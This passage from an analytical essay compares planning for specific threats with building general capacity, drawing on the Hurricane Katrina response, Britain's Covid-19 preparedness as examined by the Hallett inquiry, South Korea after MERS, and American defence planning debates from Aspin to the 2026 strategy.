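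Without communications, officials could not say what they needed. Federal officials generally waited for states to make requests, as the law then encouraged them to do. One local official complained that FEMA would not start sending buses, food or boats until someone asked for them, while a state official said he could not ask for help without knowing what was needed. FEMA had moved large stocks of food, water and ice towards the coast before the storm, but its staff struggled to track and direct the lorries. Press reports described ice lorries sitting at their destinations while the drivers called head office for instructions.

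It was unclear who had the authority to make top-level decisions. Under federal doctrine, the Secretary of Homeland Security could declare a "catastrophic incident" to send federal help faster than usual, but never did. The doctrine also created two senior posts for the same disaster. The Principal Federal Official represented the Secretary but could not give orders to the Federal Coordinating Officer, who controlled the federal resources. The government eventually ended the confusion by giving both jobs to a Coast Guard admiral, Thad Allen. President Bush and Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, also spent days arguing over who should command the National Guard troops in the state.

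These were all failures of generic capacity, and an earthquake or a large bomb in the same city would have exposed them too. Pam's planners had prepared for the right event, but knowing what was coming did not give responders the buses, radios or clear chain of command they needed.

### Did the focus on terrorism weaken the response?

Many critics blamed the country's emphasis on terrorism after 2001. In 2003 the government moved FEMA, until then an independent agency, into the new DHS, and other parts of the department took over some of its preparedness grants. The Senate committee concluded that this had weakened FEMA's relationships with state and local officials. The department's planning scenarios and grants also focused heavily on terrorism. Its officials told GAO they were less concerned about planning for natural disasters because the country had so much experience with them and data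 on them. That was true of ordinary hurricanes, but hardly anyone in office had dealt with the flooding of a large American city.

The evidence on the other side is at least as strong. The same Senate committee found that FEMA had never built the capacity to respond to a catastrophe. FEMA's slow response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida in 1992 drew fierce criticism nine years before the attacks, when the agency was still independent. And officials held the Hurricane Pam exercise after FEMA joined the new department.

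Some of the counter-terrorism work was also directly relevant to Katrina. In April 2005 officials held a large exercise called TOPOFF 3, which simulated terrorist attacks. Jenkins reports that it revealed confusion about the Principal Federal Official and the Federal Coordinating Officer, a weakness that could affect the response to any disaster. Nobody had fixed it when Katrina struck four months later, and the same two posts caused trouble. The department's inspector general did not publish his review of the exercise until November.

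The emphasis on terrorism probably did some harm, mainly by taking away FEMA's grants and attention. But it doesn't explain most of what went wrong, because a country ready for a large terrorist attack on New Orleans would have had much of what Katrina's victims needed.

### How far the two disasters can be compared

The World Trade Center covered 16 acres, while Katrina damaged about 90,000 square miles, nearly the size of the United Kingdom. New York's officials lost their operations centre and many telephone lines, but they could walk north to a part of the city with working electricity, police stations and hospitals. In Louisiana the storm wrecked responders' own homes and almost completely destroyed some local governments. Unlike New York's officials, Louisiana's had several days' warning, but they then had to keep people alive for days in a flooded city. New York's officials might have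 done little better under those conditions.

Generic capacity helps only if it survives the disaster or someone can bring replacements from outside. New York had replacements a few streets away or across the river. A city that keeps all its generic capacity in one flood zone may lose it all at once, however adaptable its staff are.

The Coast Guard offers a slightly better comparison, because it responded to both disasters and did well in both. It lost its station at Gulfport, Mississippi, to Katrina, yet it rescued or evacuated more than 33,000 people, according to the official count. As in New York, its local commanders could act without waiting for orders, and civilian boat owners joined in. Wachtendorf and Kendra think this freedom explains much of the success, and they are probably right. But the Coast Guard also had its own helicopters, boats and radios, and its crews rescue people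 from water every week. FEMA mostly coordinates other organisations' resources, so its staff would still have lacked buses even with more freedom to act.

### What changed after Katrina

Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act in October 2006. The Act kept FEMA inside the Department of Homeland Security but gave it more autonomy and made it responsible for preparedness again. It defined FEMA's main mission as protecting the country from "all hazards", including natural disasters and terrorism, within a "risk-based" system. The Trump administration later treated these two ideas as alternatives. The Act also required the head of FEMA to have emergency management experience. Once the president has declared a disaster, it lets the federal government send urgent help without waiting for a specific request from the state, which addresses the deadlock of 2005.

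Doctrine changed more slowly. In March 2008 the department replaced its National Response Plan with a National Response Framework, which no longer required the Secretary to declare an "incident of national significance". The new framework kept an annex for catastrophes, with an accelerated and "proactive" federal response. When *Emergency Management* (Jenkins, 2008) reviewed progress that June, the department was still writing the guides on how other federal agencies should carry out their roles. It also had no complete inventory of what federal agencies could do in an emergency. Almost three years after Katrina, national policy had again been issued before the plans and resources needed to carry it out were ready.

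Officials also had trouble with the relationships that Wachtendorf and Kendra considered so important. Congress had told the department to set up an advisory council by December 2006, so that state, local and private organisations could help revise the national plan. FEMA did not name the council's members until June 2007, and the council first met that October, after the department had published its draft. The department had consulted state and local officials early on, but excluded them while federal agencies reviewed the first full version.

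## What did Covid-19 show about planning around one scenario?

Officials in New Orleans had rehearsed almost exactly the disaster that came, but lacked the buses and radios to respond to it. British officials had also spent years planning for something close to the disaster they faced, but they expected an influenza pandemic, and the one that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Covid-19, concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

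Influenza and Covid-19 both spread mainly through the air, fill hospitals and keep staff at home, so a country well prepared for one should have had much of what it needed for the other. Britain did not have it, and we can trace why in some detail because Hallett's team went through more than 18,000 documents and questioned 68 witnesses.

### Two scenarios and the gap between them

Before the pandemic, Britain's classified risk assessment contained two reasonable worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people, one for an influenza pandemic and one for an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new infection other than influenza. Hallett gives the figures from the 2019 edition.

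| | Influenza pandemic | New infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Other people harmed | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Effect of control measures | Left out of the scenario | Basic contact tracing controls the outbreak |

Officials based the second scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. Britain had a single confirmed case. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had described an outbreak of about that size as likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The health department kept the small outbreak as its only scenario for a new disease, and the committee's uncertainty about larger ones did not change the plans.

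The assessment did not cover a new disease at pandemic scale. The 2014 and 2016 editions had the same gap, with 750,000 deaths in one scenario and no more than 1,000 in the other. Covid-19 fell between the two, with more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease officially recorded in the UK by June 2023, even with lockdowns and vaccines.

### How the scenarios determined what Britain built

Officials planning for influenza assumed that nobody could stop it from spreading. The government's only pandemic strategy, published in 2011, stated that it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus when it arrived in Britain. Half the population would have symptoms, and up to 2.5% of those people would die. The aim was to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Healthy people would mostly carry on as normal.

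This assumption was more reasonable for influenza than for many other diseases. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which gives contact tracers little time, and manufacturers already know how to make vaccines against it. But once planners accepted the assumption, they had no reason to build a system for mass testing or quarantine. They worked on managing deaths, covering for absent staff, deciding which patients to treat first, and drafting emergency legislation.

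For a new disease, they assumed the opposite, that tracing and isolating patients would end the outbreak. They built the means to do this, but on a tiny scale. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, NHS England commissioned four new centres for dangerous airborne diseases, with two beds each. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England, told the Inquiry that his agency used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. The agency had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing.

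The most demanding scenario that required a capability determined its scale, as with the American capability targets. The influenza scenario, with 820,000 deaths, required mortuaries, so planners thought about mortuaries on a huge scale. Only the scenario with 2,000 cases required contact tracing, so they thought about tracing on a small scale. A scenario in which containment was difficult but worth attempting would have greatly changed the scale of tracing they considered, even with far fewer deaths than the influenza scenario, whereas adding another 100,000 deaths to the influenza scenario would not have changed it.

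In February 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, based on a hypothetical outbreak in England of MERS, another dangerous coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed quarantine in hotels and asked for a plan to expand testing. That October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which began in the seventh week of a hypothetical influenza pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping it. Hallett's Covid-19 inquiry found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England had considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

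In February 2017, a committee of ministers asked officials to consider "more radical measures" to control transmission, but the board that officials set up to do the work left this out of its plan. The health department had already suspended a study of quarantine methods in East Asia because the department had too much other work.

### What happened to the 2011 strategy

The 2011 strategy was meant to work for other diseases too. It named SARS as an example and made flexibility one of its three main principles. Officials had a slogan for the idea, "ready for flu, ready for anything", which resembles the "evacuation is evacuation" reasoning of American nuclear-war planners. Foreign observers were also reassured, and Britain scored near the top of the Global Health Security Index.

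When Covid-19 arrived, the government "virtually abandoned" the strategy on its first encounter with a pandemic, Hallett writes, instead of adapting it. On 23 March 2020 the prime minister ordered people to stay at home, which officials had not planned for. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which most people stayed at home, and George Osborne, a former chancellor, did not know of any Western finance ministry that had one. Britain also had to build mass testing and tracing almost from nothing, an effort that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) examined this November.

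Some of the earlier work proved useful. Officials used the Pandemic Influenza Bill they had drafted after Exercise Cygnus as a first version of the Coronavirus Act 2020, though they had to add powers it lacked. The government's intensive planning in 2019 for a quite different emergency, leaving the European Union without a deal, also helped. According to ministers, the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom it could later move to the pandemic response. It also built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about how essential goods reached the country.

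But that planning had taken people away from pandemic work. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly for this reason, and Northern Ireland paused its guidance on expanding health and social care. So preparing for one threat gave Britain some generic capacity but delayed its preparations for another, and nobody has worked out which effect was larger.

### Was influenza the main mistake?

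Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that planning for the wrong disease was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster's effects without trying to prevent it. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, and Hallett points out that he had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018. His argument is still good, because even planners who expected a coronavirus would not have built mass testing if they assumed the virus was unstoppable. They might have built it for influenza if they had asked how to slow the disease down.

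Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed. In his view, officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but they also needed a practical plan for when everything else had failed. This seems right, because the 2011 strategy was a plan for when other measures had failed, yet it became the only plan.

Britain was not ready for influenza either. The report on Exercise Cygnus concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. By June 2020, officials had still not fully acted on 14 of the report's 22 detailed lessons, and the board responsible for the work had gone a year without meeting. Much of the unfinished work, such as expanding hospital and social care, would have helped against almost any serious disease. The choice of scenario explains the missing tests and tracers fairly well,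 but not the weakness of social care. Officials had known about that problem for years and could have fixed it without planning for a coronavirus.

A rough calculation suggests that a good deal of spending on a testing system would have been justified, though perhaps nobody would have paid for one even with the right scenario in the risk assessment. By one estimate, the government spent more than £376 billion on Covid-19. Before the pandemic, a senior health official put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Only the one in 1918 killed people in Britain on the scale of Covid-19, so suppose the chance of something that severe is 1% a year. If a standing system for testing and tracing could have cut the bill by a tenth, it would have been worth about £376 million a year, before counting any lives saved. The tenth is a guess,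 and the system might have saved much less. Ministers could still have discussed this trade-off before 2020, but nothing in the scenarios gave them a reason to.

### Hammond's defence

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that produced the risk assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that planners could not reasonably be expected to anticipate everything. The British system used risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed, and relied on people to adapt them quickly in an emergency. She said her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to write several pandemic scenarios.

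Her description of the system is close to the standard argument for capability-based planning. Her complaint about resources was also genuine, because a fairly small team was dealing with one emergency after another and had to set other work aside each time. Oliver Letwin, who had been the minister responsible for resilience, agreed that no amount of planning would let a government respond well every time, because "surprises occur".

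Hallett accepts some of this. She thinks it was rational to have an influenza scenario and a SARS-like one, and she agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But she rejects the claim that Covid-19 was unforeseeable. SARS and MERS had both appeared since 2002, and one of her experts described a coronavirus pandemic as a "reasonable bet" before 2020. In 2018 the World Health Organization had added "Disease X", an unknown infection that could cause the next pandemic, to its list of research priorities.

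Her other answer is a stronger objection to Hammond's defence. A system that relies on adapting capabilities must already have them. Public Health England could trace the contacts of a few hundred patients, and nobody could adapt that into a service for hundreds of thousands within a few weeks. By Hammond's own account, planners also used the risk assessment to decide which capabilities to have, so they didn't provide the means to contain a large outbreak because they had left that scenario out of the assessment.

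Planners could have found the missing scenario without predicting a coronavirus. They already had one scenario for a large outbreak and another for a new disease, and they only had to consider a large outbreak of a new disease. This was less obvious at the time than it looks in hindsight, because Western experts widely agreed that influenza was the greatest danger, and a list of every disease that might have caused a pandemic would have been very long.

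### More scenarios or fewer?

Since the pandemic, several senior officials have concluded that they relied too much on plans. Christopher Wormald, then the most senior civil servant in the health department, told the Inquiry that his colleagues now thought about "flexible capabilities" they could combine to suit the disease they faced. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that nobody could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities were always important.

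They are probably right, but flexibility was already official policy in 2011, and planners still have to decide how many laboratories a flexible response needs. Hallett therefore recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, instead of a single worst case. She also wants planners to give less weight to likelihood, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to endure it, and examine how one emergency might set off another. Deirdre Hine had already worried, in her 2010 review of the response to swine flu, that people would treat a worst case as a prediction.

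Hammond's objection about staff time applies to this recommendation too. Writing a separate scenario for every known virus would be unmanageable, and most would lead to the same conclusions. Planners would need less time to vary the features that change the response, such as how quickly the disease spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, how many it kills and how it travels. Two levels of each would give 16 combinations. Planners could then concentrate on the few in which the existing plan failed, much as Lempert and colleagues did with the Californian water agency. The 2011 strategy would probably have failed in any combination where a dangerous disease spread slowly enough for tracers to keep up and no vaccine existed.

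### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a traveller returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS. The disease spread through hospitals, infecting 186 people and killing 38. The authorities quarantined about 17,000 people, and many South Koreans thought their government had handled the outbreak badly.

South Korea's government then built much of what Britain lacked. Hallett describes spare beds for isolating patients, rooms equipped for ventilation and kidney dialysis, and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. The government also changed the law so that health officials could trace a patient's movements from card payments and mobile-phone locations, and regulators could approve a new test quickly in an emergency. The country detected its first cases of Covid-19 in January 2020 and soon began finding and isolating people who might spread it.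 By the end of 2021 it had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths in a population of about 52 million.

This preparation was threat-specific in that officials were trying to prevent another MERS, but most of what they built had other uses. Laboratories can look for almost any germ once scientists have designed a test for it, and an isolation room works for any contagious patient. Dialysis machines are even useful after an earthquake, when crushed muscle can cause kidney failure. Tracing is more limited. It helps against diseases that spread between people slowly enough for officials to keep up, and card payments might also lead them to a restaurant that was serving contaminated food. Almost none of this would help in a flood. It is probably best described as general capacity for contagious disease, which South Korea built on a large scale because a specific threat had frightened people there.

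South Korea was also lucky in which disease came next. Covid-19, like MERS, is caused by a coronavirus, and in early 2020 it spread slowly enough for a well-equipped country to contain outbreaks. In early 2022, the faster Omicron variant caused hundreds of thousands of cases a day and overwhelmed contact tracing, even though most South Koreans were vaccinated by then. A severe, fast-spreading influenza pandemic in 2020 could have overwhelmed contact tracing before there was a vaccine, though the laboratories and isolation rooms would still have been worth having.

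South Korea is good evidence that a country could build such a system in advance, but weaker evidence of how many lives the system saved. People there were already used to wearing masks in public and remembered MERS well, which may have made them quicker to cooperate. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, also expanded testing quickly, restricted travel early and kept Covid-19 under control for a long time. Both successes followed a frightening outbreak, so it is hard to separate the effect of preparation from that of public memory.

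British officials could have learned from MERS without having an outbreak at home. Participants in Exercise Alice asked for a briefing paper on South Korea's response, but nobody produced one. In September 2020 the health department acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' methods earlier might have helped it start building a testing system sooner.

### Planning by route of transmission

The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* replaced the 2011 document in March 2026. Ministers have moved away from planning for one disease. They now want separate response plans for the five main ways an infection can spread, rather than one plan for all diseases, as the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) sets out.

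| Route | Example | A measure that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | Influenza, Covid-19 | Ventilation |
| Oral | Cholera | Cleaning up contaminated food or water |
| Blood or sexual | HIV | Screening donated blood |
| Touch | Ebola | Gloves and gowns |
| Vector-borne (carried by a living creature) | Malaria, Zika | Controlling mosquitoes |

The UK government explains that some capabilities serve all five routes of transmission and others only one. Laboratories, clear roles and reliable data serve all five, while mosquito control serves only one. Planning by route is a middle course, similar to nuclear operators' symptom-based procedures. Doctors may be able to work out how a disease spreads before they understand much else about it, and five plans are few enough to keep up to date.

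The UK government's programme for England (2026) starts with a respiratory plan, which the health department was to adapt for the other four routes of transmission during 2026. The government has raised its targets for protective equipment to allow for infected people without symptoms and for a range of diseases. It also wants to be able to expand testing to the whole population if necessary, and is preparing a list of measures, from better ventilation to stay-at-home advice, with the likely costs and benefits of each. Ministers have allocated around £1 billion to health protection in the current spending period.

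Officials now pay more attention to who has the authority to make decisions than they did before Covid-19. They are drafting an All Pandemic Hazards Bill, due by March 2027, with modules that would let ministers choose the powers that suit a particular disease. This should work better than the old influenza bill if officials keep it up to date. In 2025 the Cabinet Office also wrote an internal document that defines who in central government takes which decisions in a pandemic.

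Even with planning by route, a respiratory plan written in 2019 could have had the same gap as the influenza plan, because influenza, SARS and Covid-19 are all respiratory diseases. They differed in how fast they spread, how many people they killed and whether people without symptoms passed them on. British planners need scenarios that vary these features within each route, as Hallett recommended. The published worst case does not yet do this. It describes an uncontrolled respiratory pandemic with 840,000 deaths, which is very close to the influenza scenario of 2019. The classified assessment has included more general disease scenarios since 2022, but outsiders cannot see how varied they are.

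How a disease spreads may also be unclear when officials have to make the most important decisions. In early 2020 experts disagreed about how far Covid-19 spread through the air, and many people spent weeks disinfecting surfaces. Some diseases spread by more than one route. An official who has to choose among five plans on the first day could choose the wrong one, so all five should start with the same steps.

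### What Exercise Pegasus has shown so far

The government tested some of this in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, which involved thousands of people from all four nations of the UK. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. On three days in September and October, participants responded to the virus's emergence, then tried to contain it, and then worked to limit the damage once it had spread.

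This exercise was better than Exercise Cygnus in two ways. Participants had to try to contain the disease, and organisers deliberately chose one unlike those Britain had recently faced. Ministers say the lessons will apply to many diseases and several routes of transmission. That is plausible for lessons about who makes which decisions, but an exercise with one virus cannot show whether Britain could control a disease carried by mosquitoes.

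The early findings are mostly about coordination. The UK government reports that decision-making roles, frameworks and guidance need to be clearer, particularly for local organisations. Departments also need to agree in advance which workers should get protective equipment first if there is a shortage. Local responders had already raised similar problems in Exercise Solaris, a discussion exercise held to prepare for Pegasus. Seventeen of the local partnerships that handle emergencies gave feedback, and their complaints included inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local-government magazine The MJ. These weaknesses would also cause problems in a flood or a cyber attack.

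A fourth phase, on recovery, was planned for summer 2026, and a minister told the House of Lords in January that the full report would follow this winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The report does not seem to have appeared by early December. Hallett had recommended that governments publish such reports within three months of an exercise. More than a year has passed since the third day of Pegasus, though ministers can reply that the exercise was not complete without its recovery phase. The most useful figures to publish would be how many people a day Britain could have tested and traced during the containment phase, and how long it would have taken to reach that number.

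## What does military experience of surprise show?

British officials are still working out how many kinds of pandemic to plan for. American defence planners have argued about a similar choice since the Cold War ended. They have far more money at stake, because a ship or aircraft ordered now may serve for decades against an enemy they can't yet identify. Unlike pandemic planners, they also face opponents who try to surprise them. Military experience gives some support to building broad capabilities. But planners with long lists of scenarios have still failed to foresee the war they had to fight, and the armies that adapted well usually had time to adapt.

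### Two wars in the 1990s

In 1993, Defense Secretary Les Aspin's Bottom-Up Review stopped sizing American forces against the Soviet Union and instead required them to be able to win two smaller wars at nearly the same time. The scenarios were an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean invasion of South Korea.

This was threat-specific planning, but the two-war rule also had a more general purpose. *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the rule let the country fight one war without leaving itself exposed elsewhere. Aspin's staff also worked out the forces each war would require and showed how they had reached the numbers.

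In his 2002 RAND study, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, Paul Davis calls the older method of planning a "trick". Since the early 1960s, planners had based requirements on the most demanding enemy, although defence secretaries knew they would use the forces in quite different wars. This worked because the Soviet Union could challenge the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space, so a force ready for all of that could do most other things too.

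Iraq and North Korea were much weaker and posed narrower problems. Planners assumed larger armies than either country seemed likely to have, which helped to justify a large force but not a more varied one. The scenarios also specified details such as how much warning the United States would get, and Davis complains that officials came to treat these illustrations as predictions. In 1990 General Colin Powell had suggested planning for two generic wars, one in the "East" and one in the "West", but Aspin rejected such scenarios as too abstract.

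### How Davis would test a force

Davis wanted planners to prepare for a wide range of conflicts and circumstances, on a budget that forces them to choose. They would first list plausible conflicts. His own list has 15, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an American attack on Latin American drug lords. They would then pick out difficult missions that recur, set a standard for each, and test possible forces under many conditions, much as analysts do in robust decision making.

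One of his missions is to halt an invading army within 100 kilometres using only air and missile strikes. A simplified version of his model, which uses figures he tests but leaves out reinforcements, shows why the conditions matter. Suppose 200 aircraft can each destroy four armoured vehicles a day once the enemy's air defences have been suppressed, which takes one day. If the invaders give up after losing 1,000 vehicles, the aircraft need another day and a quarter to stop them. An army moving at 35 kilometres a day would have advanced about 79 kilometres by then.

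| Conditions | Distance the invaders advance |
|---|---|
| As above | 79 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 219 km |
| The army moves at 70 km a day | 158 km |
| The invaders stop only after losing 3,000 vehicles | 166 km |
| All three changes together | 613 km |

A planner with a single scenario might never discover that the same 200 aircraft are enough in one war and far too few in another. The exercise also helps in deciding what to buy. If the air defences would otherwise hold out for five days, another 100 aircraft would shorten the advance by only about 15 kilometres, whereas suppressing the defences within a day would shorten it by 140 kilometres.

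Even here, a specific case influenced the standard. Davis chose 100 kilometres partly because that distance would matter in defending Kuwait. Similarly, American officials later used an anthrax attack to set the target for handing out drugs in any epidemic.

Davis handles the budget by scoring each possible purchase for its effect on different kinds of war and on other aims, such as reassuring allies. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the existing force scores 5 out of 10. A $50 million package of small guided bombs and a $600 million squadron of F-22 fighters would each raise the score to 6.2, and a standing joint headquarters would raise it to 6.8 for $250 million. Officials looking for value would therefore buy the bombs and headquarters long before the fighters. The scores depend on how much weight leaders give each aim, and Davis admits that they have no rigorous method for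 choosing those weights.

Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008), in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense*, recommend choosing test cases that together stress a force in every critical way, so that a force that passes them all will probably cope with a real crisis that matches none of them. The aim is sensible, but planners can check only for the kinds of stress they have thought of.

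### American policy since 2001

The Pentagon adopted the capabilities-based approach in its defence review of 30 September 2001. Officials had written most of the review before the attacks on New York and Washington. That year William Schneider, chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, supported the approach in *U.S. Defense Strategy*, arguing that it was no longer practical to design American forces around one enemy. But he also expected flexible forces to require closer study of enemies, because the country would need excellent intelligence to notice new threats early enough to adapt to them.

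Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan soon needed help with the wars they were already fighting. By 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates was planning mainly for specific, current dangers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009). He planned to add some 20,000 soldiers to the Army, while the Air Force turned towards drones and aircraft suited to smaller wars. The magazine's publisher, an association that supports the Air Force, regretted the change but wanted a mix of threat-based and capability-based planning.

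The Pentagon also gradually weakened the two-war rule and gave it up in the 2010s, as the Human Security Centre describes. Its 2018 strategy named China and Russia as its main priorities. Planners now assumed that the United States would fight only one major power at a time, as the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* explains. The 2022 strategy put China ahead of Russia.

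The Trump administration issued the current National Defense Strategy on 23 January 2026. Its first priority is defending the United States itself, and its second is deterring China. After those come getting allies to do more and American factories to produce more weapons. McBrien (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* that the administration still worries about enemies in different regions attacking at the same time, which it calls the "simultaneity problem". It plans to leave the second war to allies, so if the United States were fighting China, the European members of NATO would have to deal with Russia.

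Classified guidance from March 2025 reportedly went further, making the Pentagon's "sole pacing scenario" a Chinese attempt to seize Taiwan while the United States also defends its own territory. That is close to the single-enemy planning Davis wanted to end. It may work better than the Iraqi and Korean scenarios did, because China, like the Soviet Union, is a large opponent with many kinds of weapons. But CSIS points out that the United States could still face more than one major war at a time, even if it plans for only one. The Stimson Center criticizes the administration for claiming to concentrate on the greatest threat while also promising to deal with the lesser ones.

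### Does naming an enemy show how much is enough?

Michael Pietrucha, an American colonel, criticizes the capabilities-based approach in USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015). If planners don't name an enemy, he argues, they have no geography, allies or enemy habits to judge a weapon by. A short-range stealth fighter looks excellent in Europe, which has plenty of airfields. Against China, he thinks, its only workable base would be Okinawa, which Chinese missiles could destroy, so range and payload would matter more than stealth. Without a named enemy, he fears, any advanced device counts as good if someone can imagine a use for it, so each service can justify whatever it already wanted to buy.

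A named enemy can give planners a definite target. *Reshaping the U.S. Military with a New Force Planning Construct* (2020), an essay from the Center for a New American Security, recommends two targets that David Ochmanek of RAND had proposed. American forces should be able to destroy about 350 Chinese ships or 2,500 Russian armoured vehicles in the first 72 hours of a war. Officials can check whether they have enough missiles to meet targets like these.

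Davis had already answered much of Pietrucha's argument in 2002. He called the usual contrast between capability-based and "threat-based planning" a red herring, because nobody seriously wanted to spend nearly $400 billion a year insuring against threats in the abstract. Planners need specific scenarios, and he objected only to relying on one or two. Officials with a limited budget must also turn down some programmes. CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary, also argues that the debate is largely false, since both sides study threats and differ mainly in how many they examine. Ochmanek's targets fit both approaches, because they are capabilities with a stated standard and were set with named enemies in mind.

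I think most readers of both arguments would agree that Davis is right about the method, but Pietrucha has a better case about how officials use it.

The scoring restrains spending only if leaders reject the programmes that score badly. That is hard, according to Davis (2007) in *Rethinking Defense Planning*, because Congress reacts fiercely when an administration tries to cancel a well-funded programme, and budget cutters punish managers who admit to holding reserves.

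Naming an enemy doesn't guarantee restraint either. The Trump administration ranks its opponents clearly, but the public version of its strategy doesn't discuss how large the forces should be. Outsiders therefore can't use it to judge how large a force is enough, the way they could with Aspin's review.

Pietrucha's favourite example also supports Davis in one respect. He praises AirLand Battle, a doctrine the US Army developed around 1980 to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe, and notes that it produced the force that fought Iraq in 1991. That force won against a different enemy in a desert. Preparation for a specific enemy carried over, probably because the Soviet army was such a demanding opponent that preparing for it covered much of what Iraq could do.

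### Kuwait, Afghanistan and Iraq

According to the CSIS commentary, events since the 1990s have vindicated Davis, because the United States invaded Iraq, not the other way round, and North Korea never invaded the South. The Korean half of this argument is weak. If American forces deterred an invasion, then planning for one worked, and the outcome would look the same as if North Korea had never intended to attack.

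Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is the best example in favour of planning for a specific threat. From 1983, US Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had used its Internal Look exercises to practise stopping a Soviet invasion of Iran. *Exercise Internal Look*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes how General Norman Schwarzkopf changed the enemy to Iraq for the July 1990 exercise, after the Iran-Iraq War had ended. Iraqi troops began massing near Kuwait that month, and Schwarzkopf's staff were astonished to see the troops make almost the same moves as the enemy in the recent exercise. Iraq invaded on 2 August.

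The rehearsal did not save Kuwait, because most of the American forces were in the United States or Germany. Like the Hurricane Pam planners in Louisiana, Schwarzkopf's staff had only a draft plan and no finished schedule for moving troops. But they knew roughly what to send, and Iraq gave them more than five months to send it before the coalition attacked. They had also prepared for the right war because Schwarzkopf dropped an old scenario when conditions changed, a habit Davis would encourage.

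According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, nobody mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing as defense secretary in March 1989, less than two years before the Gulf War. Cheney later thanked Harold Brown, who had run the Pentagon in the late 1970s, for starting weapons programmes that helped to win the war, such as the F-117 stealth aircraft. Brown could not have known that they would be used against Iraq.

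In September 2001 the Pentagon had no ready plan for a ground war in Afghanistan. It began bombing on 7 October, 26 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and the Taliban lost Kabul on 13 November. Special forces directed aircraft against Taliban positions while Afghan allies did most of the fighting. B-52 bombers, which the Air Force had bought to drop nuclear weapons on the Soviet Union, dropped satellite-guided bombs on trenches. As in New York, existing relationships helped, because CIA officers already knew leaders of the Northern Alliance, the Taliban's main Afghan opponents.

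This was a striking success for generic capacity, but against a weak opponent with few air defences. The Taliban later recovered, fought for almost twenty years and retook Kabul in 2021. Generic military skill was enough for the Americans to remove a government quickly, but not to build a lasting one.

Iraq was different because American planners had studied it for more than a decade. When American forces invaded in 2003, the opening campaign went about as well as advocates of fast, high-technology warfare had hoped. Davis writes that the forces and their doctrine were unprepared for the insurgency that followed, and after four years the forces were still adapting. Senior policymakers had insisted that stabilising the country would not be a problem, and the military had little interest in stabilisation, so nobody planned for it adequately.

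They also lacked equipment. Around 2000, many planners wanted to cut the Army by another 20%, and building a new generation of heavy armoured vehicles was deeply unpopular. After insurgents began killing soldiers with roadside bombs, the Pentagon eventually placed an urgent order for heavily protected vehicles known as MRAPs. Armies in southern Africa had used vehicles with blast-deflecting hulls since the 1970s, but the Pentagon had not expected to need many of them.

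Iraq is therefore evidence against both threat-based and capabilities-based planning. Planners had named the right country but imagined the wrong kind of war, with tanks crossing a border. Capabilities-based planning had been official policy since 2001, yet it did not produce the missing forces. Davis's own list of 15 conflicts includes invading a hostile state to change its government, but not occupying the country afterwards. The nearest entry is an intervention like the one in Kosovo, to stop irregular forces from killing civilians.

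Air & Space Forces Magazine lists the Iraqi insurgency and the Taliban's revival among the surprises it blames on threat-based planning. Both happened after Rumsfeld replaced that approach with capability-based planning, so they are poor evidence against it. A better explanation for Iraq is that leaders did not want to think about a long occupation. Neither approach prevents this, because the same leaders approve the scenarios. During the 1999 Kosovo war, officers likewise believed they were not allowed to plan in detail for a ground invasion that might be needed if the bombing failed.

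### Israel and the anti-tank missiles

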